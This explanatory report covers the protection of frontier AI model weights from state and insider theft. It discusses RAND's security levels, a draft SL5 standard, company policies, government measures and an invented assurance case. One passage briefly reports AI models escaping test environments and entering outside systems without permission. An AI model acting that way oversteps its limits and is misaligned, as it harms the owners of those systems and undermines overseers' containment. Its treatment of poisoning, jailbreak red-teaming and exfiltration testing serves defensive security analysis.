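The buildings would follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. They would have no windows except where safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-door entrances to prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Racks holding model weights would need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal by a factor of ten billion.

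AI chips would have to block the computer they sit in from reading their memory, even if an intruder fully controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of this protection depends on the main processor. Commercial chips also generally aren't designed to resist physical attack. A company has to request such features while the chip maker is still designing the chip.

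Attackers can also reach a sealed network through its training data, which has to come from outside. The draft requires companies to hold all of this data in a separate area and screen it for text or code meant to corrupt a model. According to the draft, nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a skilled adversary.

Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels. Staff would fill in a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances complete, and those in the top two levels would also have interviews. The company would hold the same kind of files that intruders stole from OPM, and would have to protect them too.

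The draft asks for government help most clearly on vetting. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and state privacy laws may limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Government cooperation could also give companies access to encryption devices certified by the NSA and to chip factories that the Defense Department trusts.

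The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, whereas a government official would certify an intelligence agency's. The draft lists whether this gives real assurance as an open question. The Defense Department's experience with contractors who vouched for their own security suggests that it gives very little.

### What the draft requires companies to test

The draft requires little adversarial testing, and no control requires a red team to attack the whole system. One NIST control requires companies to test whether data can leave the network, but the draft lets each company decide how often. Companies must also check a sample of chips before accepting them, for instance to see whether they reject unsigned code. Software must undergo testing suited to a state adversary before it enters an enclave.

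RAND's SL3, two levels lower, requires more than this. The gap may close in later versions, because the older baselines that the full standard will build on include penetration testing. Red teaming still belongs in a document about long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues could say that a company can hire a red team faster than it can build a data centre, but few testers can imitate a billion-dollar state operation, and most of them presumably work for governments. Arranging to borrow them could take as long as building the data centre.

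Practical work on SL5 may be further along than the written standard. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's group is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. These would be a good place for a red team to start, since a failure there would harm nobody and the designers could still change the plans.

### SAFE-AI and NIST's overlays

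MITRE's SAFE-AI, published in 2025, also connects threats to NIST's catalogue. It uses ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI, to examine how attacks could affect four parts of a system: the AI model, its data, the platform it runs on and the surrounding environment. It then identifies the SP 800-53 controls relevant to each. This suits an agency that has bought an AI product and needs to know what to ask about it. But SAFE-AI does not grade attackers by strength, so a developer can't use it to determine how much protection is enough against a state.

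NIST is writing its own overlays. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, four for organisations that use or adapt AI and one for developers. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after the White House told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By then the project had produced a concept paper and an annotated outline of one overlay, for predictive AI.

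That outline, which NIST (2026) released in January, assumes a moderate-impact system that already has the moderate baseline. This is reasonable for a hospital that predicts how many beds it will need, but the same assumption in an overlay for developers would set the starting point much too low for a company whose model weights a foreign state wants. NIST has not yet said what the developers' overlay will assume.

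### Does starting from threats make a better list?

Unlike NIST's impact levels, RAND's scale accounts for who is attacking. It also discourages lopsided spending. RAND points out that better software security doesn't make up for an unguarded door or an administrator who takes bribes, so the least protected route to the weights determines a company's actual level.

But a list based on threats goes out of date as the threats change. RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). If criminals can now get zero-days in bulk, their score for that method rises above 1, and under RAND's rule some protections move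 from SL4 down to SL3. A company that meets the 2024 version of SL3 might then no longer stop the criminals SL3 is meant to stop.

RAND could rerun the scoring every year, an advantage over the Defense Department's Level 3, which needs a new regulation for each change. The scores would still be expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

Deriving controls from threats also doesn't show whether the controls work. An assessor could mark all 43 of the draft's controls as met from documents alone, without learning that a forgotten maintenance cable bypasses the limit on outgoing data. RAND's levels partly avoid this problem because they require test attacks on the system. The SL5 draft would be much stronger if it also required them and set a minimum frequency.

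### Cost, slower research and secrecy

RAND warns that cost and effort rise sharply from each level to the next, and Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the cost of their standard. They recommend that companies prepare now so that they can adopt it later, and pay the full cost only if they need it. This is sensible for buildings, since shielding a new one is cheaper than rebuilding an old one. It works less well for the model, because if a company trains it on an ordinary network and then spends six months moving it to a sealed one, an intelligence service may already have a copy. The company therefore has to decide before training starts whether to use a sealed network.

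Others want the government to help secure AI companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a proposal from the RAND team's side for a national sprint towards SL5. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. There is a good case for public funding, because a theft would harm many people besides the shareholders, and a company that pays for SL5 alone gives an advantage to rivals that spend less on security.

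The most serious objection to SL5 is that sealed networks and signed code would slow researchers who now try dozens of ideas a day. Training one model across several distant sites might also become impossible, since the enclaves can't be networked together. Thiergart and colleagues reply that most experiments can run outside the enclaves, in confined areas of the sealed network where AI-written code needs no full human review. This would help with small experiments, but much less with studying or retraining the largest model, because that work requires the model's weights. A company might accept the delay if it believed that a rival state would otherwise copy its work within weeks. Without that belief, or a law, competition will probably push it to postpone these measures.

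Legal pressure is growing but remains general. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires large developers to protect their model weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

Sealed buildings, staff monitoring and restrictions on former employees would also make companies harder for outsiders to scrutinise, at a time when the public has more reason to want to know what they are doing. RAND's scale partly addresses this, because a company can tell regulators which attackers it is prepared for without publishing the details of its defences. Regulators would still need someone independent to check the claim.

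### Which level have companies reached?

In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force later wrote that current best practice at frontier companies fell short of SL5, and that on the default path these companies would probably automate AI research before reaching it.

The most recent estimate is below the level either statement required. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing them below SL3.

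The difference matters because SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. A company just short of SL3 may be unable to stop a single disgruntled engineer. Even a company that fully meets SL3 has not prepared for the operations that RAND estimates leading states can each carry out more than 100 times a year.

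## How frontier AI companies check their own security

People familiar with confidential reviews estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3. The companies mostly publish policies, plans and reports on their models. Outsiders can learn from these which attackers a company prepares for, but very little about how its network has held up under attack.

### Two kinds of red team

At an AI company, "red team" usually means people who try to make a model misbehave, such as by getting it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Their work may not test the company's network at all. A security red team tries to break into the network and reach the model's weights. A company needs both, because a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

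Company documents make it easy to confuse testing a model's safeguards with testing the security of its weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a goal for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in the company's bounty programmes combined. Jailbreaks are ways around a model's safeguards, so Anthropic could meet that goal without anyone learning more about how well it guards the weights.

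Mitch and colleagues found in 2025 that Google and Microsoft had in-house teams that tested their models and in-house teams that tested their networks. OpenAI and Anthropic had teams that tested their models, and in some cases seemed to occasionally hire outsiders to test their networks.

### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, auditors look at how an organisation assesses its risks, chooses its controls and reviews them. Neither specifies what kind of attacker the company must be able to withstand.

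AI companies have not settled on one security standard. According to Mitch and colleagues, the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on sources including NIST's catalogue, SOC 2, RAND's levels, NSA guidance and an ISO standard for managing AI. The companies also differed over which model abilities should trigger stronger security. Google, for example, tightened its security after deciding that a version of Gemini was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks. Other companies were less open, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had dismissed the idea that advanced AI threatened society.

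A certificate may also cover the wrong systems. US agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services that the government had already approved. Mitch and colleagues point out that this let the developers sell to agencies without applying the full set of federal controls to the systems where they build their models. OpenAI's newer FedRAMP certification is for its product ChatGPT, and a customer would have to read the certification's exact scope to know whether it includes the systems that hold OpenAI's next model. The key that opened the State Department's mailboxes came from a Microsoft consumer system, which the assessors of Microsoft's government service may never have examined.

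### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic now promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3, a level on its own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. In 2024 the ASL-3 security standard covered activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

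Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, also excluded more insiders from its security standard. According to Anthropic's public change log, the policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. For example, the standard no longer covered a junior engineer with no special skill at theft whom an intelligence service might pressure through relatives abroad.

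Anthropic described the revision as minor. Eight days later it announced it was activating ASL-3 protections, so critics could reasonably suspect that it had adjusted the standard to fit what it could do. Writing down an exclusion is still better than implying that a company can stop everyone. But RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company that excludes the most dangerous insiders can't use ASL-3 as evidence that it has reached SL3.

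Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
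| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Replace the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, and safeguards against insiders up to the chief executive |

The last row is one level below what the SL5 Task Force wants for a company whose AI does nearly all of its AI research. Anthropic recommends that even users backed by top-tier states should gain little from stealing weights, but SL4 isn't meant to stop those states' top-priority operations. The policy allows some adjustment because its requirement depends on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime.

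Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it is weaker when applied to security, because a company that guards its weights well can keep them from being stolen however careless its rivals are. It still has some force, because strong security slows research and a company that falls behind loses influence over the others.

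### Plans without results

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3, many of which it said were already in place. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and each request would need a hardware key, a written reason and another employee's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software, as in Australia's Essential Eight. The company would plant fake weights as decoys, sweep its offices for listening devices, and hire outside red teams to simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers.

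The list is good and covers several methods that states use. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding. They were also plans, so they could not include how far the testers got, how long the defenders took to notice them, or what the company fixed.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required Risk Reports, which explain how its models might cause harm and what the company does to prevent it. Anthropic removes sensitive details before publishing them. Under its plan for the highest threshold, at least one disinterested outside expert reviews the reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request such a review and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but reading a report doesn't test a network's defenses the way attacking it would.

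Anthropic could publish more without helping intruders. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late. It could report on security exercises as openly, giving the date, what the testers started with, how many weeks they worked and when somebody noticed them. GAO published similar figures about weapons it did not name.

The companies have disclosed more about accidents in which their models broke into other people's systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. None of these was an intrusion into the company, and they differ from the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights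 that RAND cites. But they matter for security because a thief might be able to send data out through the same unintended route that lets a model reach the internet.

### What governments ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order directed the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

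The order does not ask developers to document their own security or carry out test attacks on their own systems. It also forbids using the scheme as a mandatory licence. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, which may benefit developers indirectly. Early access also gives a foreign intelligence service another place to look for an unreleased model. To address this risk, the order makes the access subject to cybersecurity and insider-threat protections.

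The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump. He called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. The accord has four layers, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and a board committee oversees all of this.

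The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
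| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent directors meet to review compliance |

No date says when the auditors have to finish.

An auditor could satisfy the accord without looking at how the company protects its weights. The first layer covers what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". The third layer covers whether the controls are "operating as intended", which an auditor could judge from records, from attacks or from both. The choice matters a great deal, because the detection system that missed the SolarWinds back door was operating as intended.

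The companies could include weight security. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord does not prevent them from asking the auditor to commission a red team.

State laws mainly require protection and documentation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in a separate document. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require large developers to protect their weights as well as describe how they do it.

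The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to document which kinds of attacker their protections should stop. The code's recommended measures include outside security reviews and red-teaming of networks and buildings. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

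### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared older security regimes and concluded that a regime for AI developers would need clear requirements, independent checks, consequences for those who fail, and an overseer with enough authority and staff. In the older regimes, more organisations fell short when one of these was weak.

US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators to enforce them, about one for every 17,000 organisations. The electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not follow it, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise them. Frontier AI should be easier to oversee in one respect, because it has so few companies that a regulator could get to know each one.

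RAND's report offers four options and rates each of them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Avoids burdening companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law with security standards that a regulator enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation as a condition of selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

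The first option would sort developers by the computing power they use in training. Those that use more than 10²⁶ operations would have to write a plan for stopping state attackers, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and undergo regular audits and penetration tests by government teams. Fines might start at $100,000 for late reporting and at $10 million for the worst failures, which would also incur $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. Total fines would be capped at perhaps 2% of annual revenue. Even these rules would aim only for SL3 and SL4, so a developer could comply fully and remain vulnerable to a state's top-priority operation.

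The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations are to tell which approach works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The "high" rating for a law therefore rests on its legal force and reach, which are good reasons to expect compliance. Federal agencies' experience with FISMA leaves open whether compliance would stop an intelligence service.

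The White House accord falls somewhere between the last two options. Like a certification scheme, it has outside auditors, but it has no common standard for them to apply and no certificate that could be withdrawn. That position puts it near the bottom of RAND's ratings for security and near the top for convenience.

### Borrowing the government's attackers

Whichever option policymakers choose, Mitch and colleagues want government red teams to test AI companies' networks. The NSA, CISA and the armed services all have such teams. Some use classified intelligence to imitate the methods of particular states, which a commercial firm can't do. Government teams also run longer campaigns. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, whereas CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise lasted about eight. Government testers also have experience with isolated networks, which would be useful if companies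 built the sealed enclaves in the SL5 draft.

Some agencies already test defence contractors and infrastructure operators free of charge, so extending the service to a handful of AI companies would be a small policy change. Finding testers would be harder, because military red teams are short of staff and CISA lost many of its contract testers in 2025.

AI companies may not want government agencies to test their security. Testers would see trade secrets and perhaps customers' data, and they might disrupt a training run. A company may also fear that an agency that finds embarrassing flaws will demand more regulation. RAND's report suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which attackers and defenders work together openly, so that they learn to trust each other. This is a sensible first step, and defenders learn quickly from watching an attack. But the exercise can't measure whether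 they would have noticed the attack on their own, so unannounced tests would have to follow.

### An argument for one weight store

Anthropic now recommends that AI developers make "a strong argument" that theft or misuse of their models will not greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, rather than follow fixed safety levels. It admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ a lot from another's. Engineers in other fields use a structured version called an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. The following example is invented, but a company could produce every part of it.

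Suppose a company keeps the two-terabyte weights of its best model in one store. Hardware limits the data leaving the store to 10 megabits a second, so copying out all the weights would take about 19 days. The company claims that a criminal gang or a team of corporate spies, starting with an engineer's stolen account and working for three months, could not get a complete copy out before the company stopped them.

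Because the claim specifies the attacker, the starting point, the time and the loss, a critic can easily see that it doesn't cover an intelligence service or an administrator who can switch off the limit.

**Evidence that the controls run.** Sixty accounts can read the store. Every day a program checks that each one requires a hardware key and a second person's approval, and that the limit is on. In 90 days it makes 5,400 account checks, and 99.9% pass. But all six failures are from one account, used by a backup program, that stood open for six days in a row. An intruder who found it on the first day could have copied about a third of the weights.

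**Results of threat-led tests.** Outside testers start with an engineer's account. On the 23rd day, they find a second copy of the weights on a server set up for debugging. The copy is not in the inventory, so the daily checks never covered it, and nothing limits the data leaving the server. The company erases the copy, searches for others and invites the testers back. They make 12 more attempts by different routes, and all fail. Twelve failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence (the exact form of the rule of three).

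To test detection, a manager has someone start copying a dummy file from the store at the permitted speed, without warning the security staff. In 20 such drills, the staff always stop the copying before the 19 days are up, although the slowest response takes 11 days. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

A thief has to reach the weights and then finish copying them unnoticed. If the tests and drills are a fair guide to the attacker in the claim, the chance of both is at most about

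0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 3%

The company can be at least 90% confident of this, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low.

A good reviewer would challenge that figure, because a thief who stores the numbers less precisely could copy a quarter-size file in under five days. If the staff took longer than that in three of the 20 drills, the failure rate for detection could be as high as 34%, which would raise the combined figure from 3% to about 8%. The company would do better to lower the limit on outgoing data or speed up its response than to argue about the statistics.

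Multiplying the two figures also assumes that an intruder who gets past the controls is no better at hiding than the employee in the drill. If the skill that gets an intruder past the controls also helps them hide, the drills are a poor guide to detection, and the combined chance could be close to the full 22%. The testers' attempts were also not independent, because the same people made them all.

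Other doubts are not quantified. There may be a third copy of the weights, two employees might conspire to approve each other's requests, or the company that made the limiting hardware might have shipped it with a back door. The argument should list these doubts, and a named executive should either accept them in writing, as officials do when they sign an authorization to operate, or pay to reduce them. The argument should also have an expiry date, because one engineer can quickly make the evidence obsolete, as the debugging server showed.

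Each approach revealed a fault that the other missed. The daily checks caught the open backup account, which the testers might never have tried, and the testers found the server that was not on anyone's list. An auditor hired under the White House accord could ask for an argument like this one and would learn more from it than from a certificate.

### What should come first?

A company that can't do everything at once has to choose where to start, and experts disagree about the order.

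One argument for starting with a baseline is that red teams usually find ordinary weaknesses, which many of the successful tactics in the Bank of England's tests exploited. Few people can imitate an intelligence service, and finding unchanged default passwords wastes their time. Defenders also need logs and an inventory before they can learn much from an attack. A company without them may not be able to tell the testers' traces from those of a real intruder, and OPM missed its second intruder partly for that reason.

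Nobody ever finishes implementing a baseline of security controls. US agencies have been working on theirs since 2002. A company that waits to test its controls until they are all in place will never test them, and it won't know which of the remaining gaps a thief would use. Managers of weapon programmes worked this way for years and were confident that their systems were secure.

A company that starts with a test finds its most dangerous gap early. RAND's experts did not agree on which measures help most, and a simulated attack on the company's own network gives at least a partial answer. The test can also persuade executives. One who would put off a request for better access controls may approve it the same day after watching testers open the folder that holds the model weights.

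Red teams follow a few routes of attack and stop when they succeed, so a company may fix the weaknesses on those routes and neglect the rest. The company also has to order shielded buildings and new chip features years before a red team could show that they were missing.

Others doubt that either approach can protect a company well enough without government help. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that robust protection against states would require help from national security agencies, according to a summary titled *responsible scaling policy v3*. Governments know which foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies. But one industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that officials share too many technical details, which companies can often find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend.

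Governments can also help companies screen their staff. When US chemical plants had to screen staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Agencies could screen AI staff for ties to foreign intelligence services and return a pass or fail. Full security clearances would be harder, because they are open only to US citizens and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Screening also produces false matches, and it would miss anyone a foreign service recruits afterwards.

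The case for state help is strong at SL5 but much weaker at the level the companies have reached. They don't need the NSA to find stray copies of their weights, require two people to approve access, or hire an outside red team. A company that treats government help as indispensable may put off work it could do now, much as the 1967 nuclear rule excuses reactor owners from preparing for a foreign enemy. The government also isn't always a reliable partner. It lost the security files of 21.5 million people, and it cut its own red teams when it already had too few testers for its networks.
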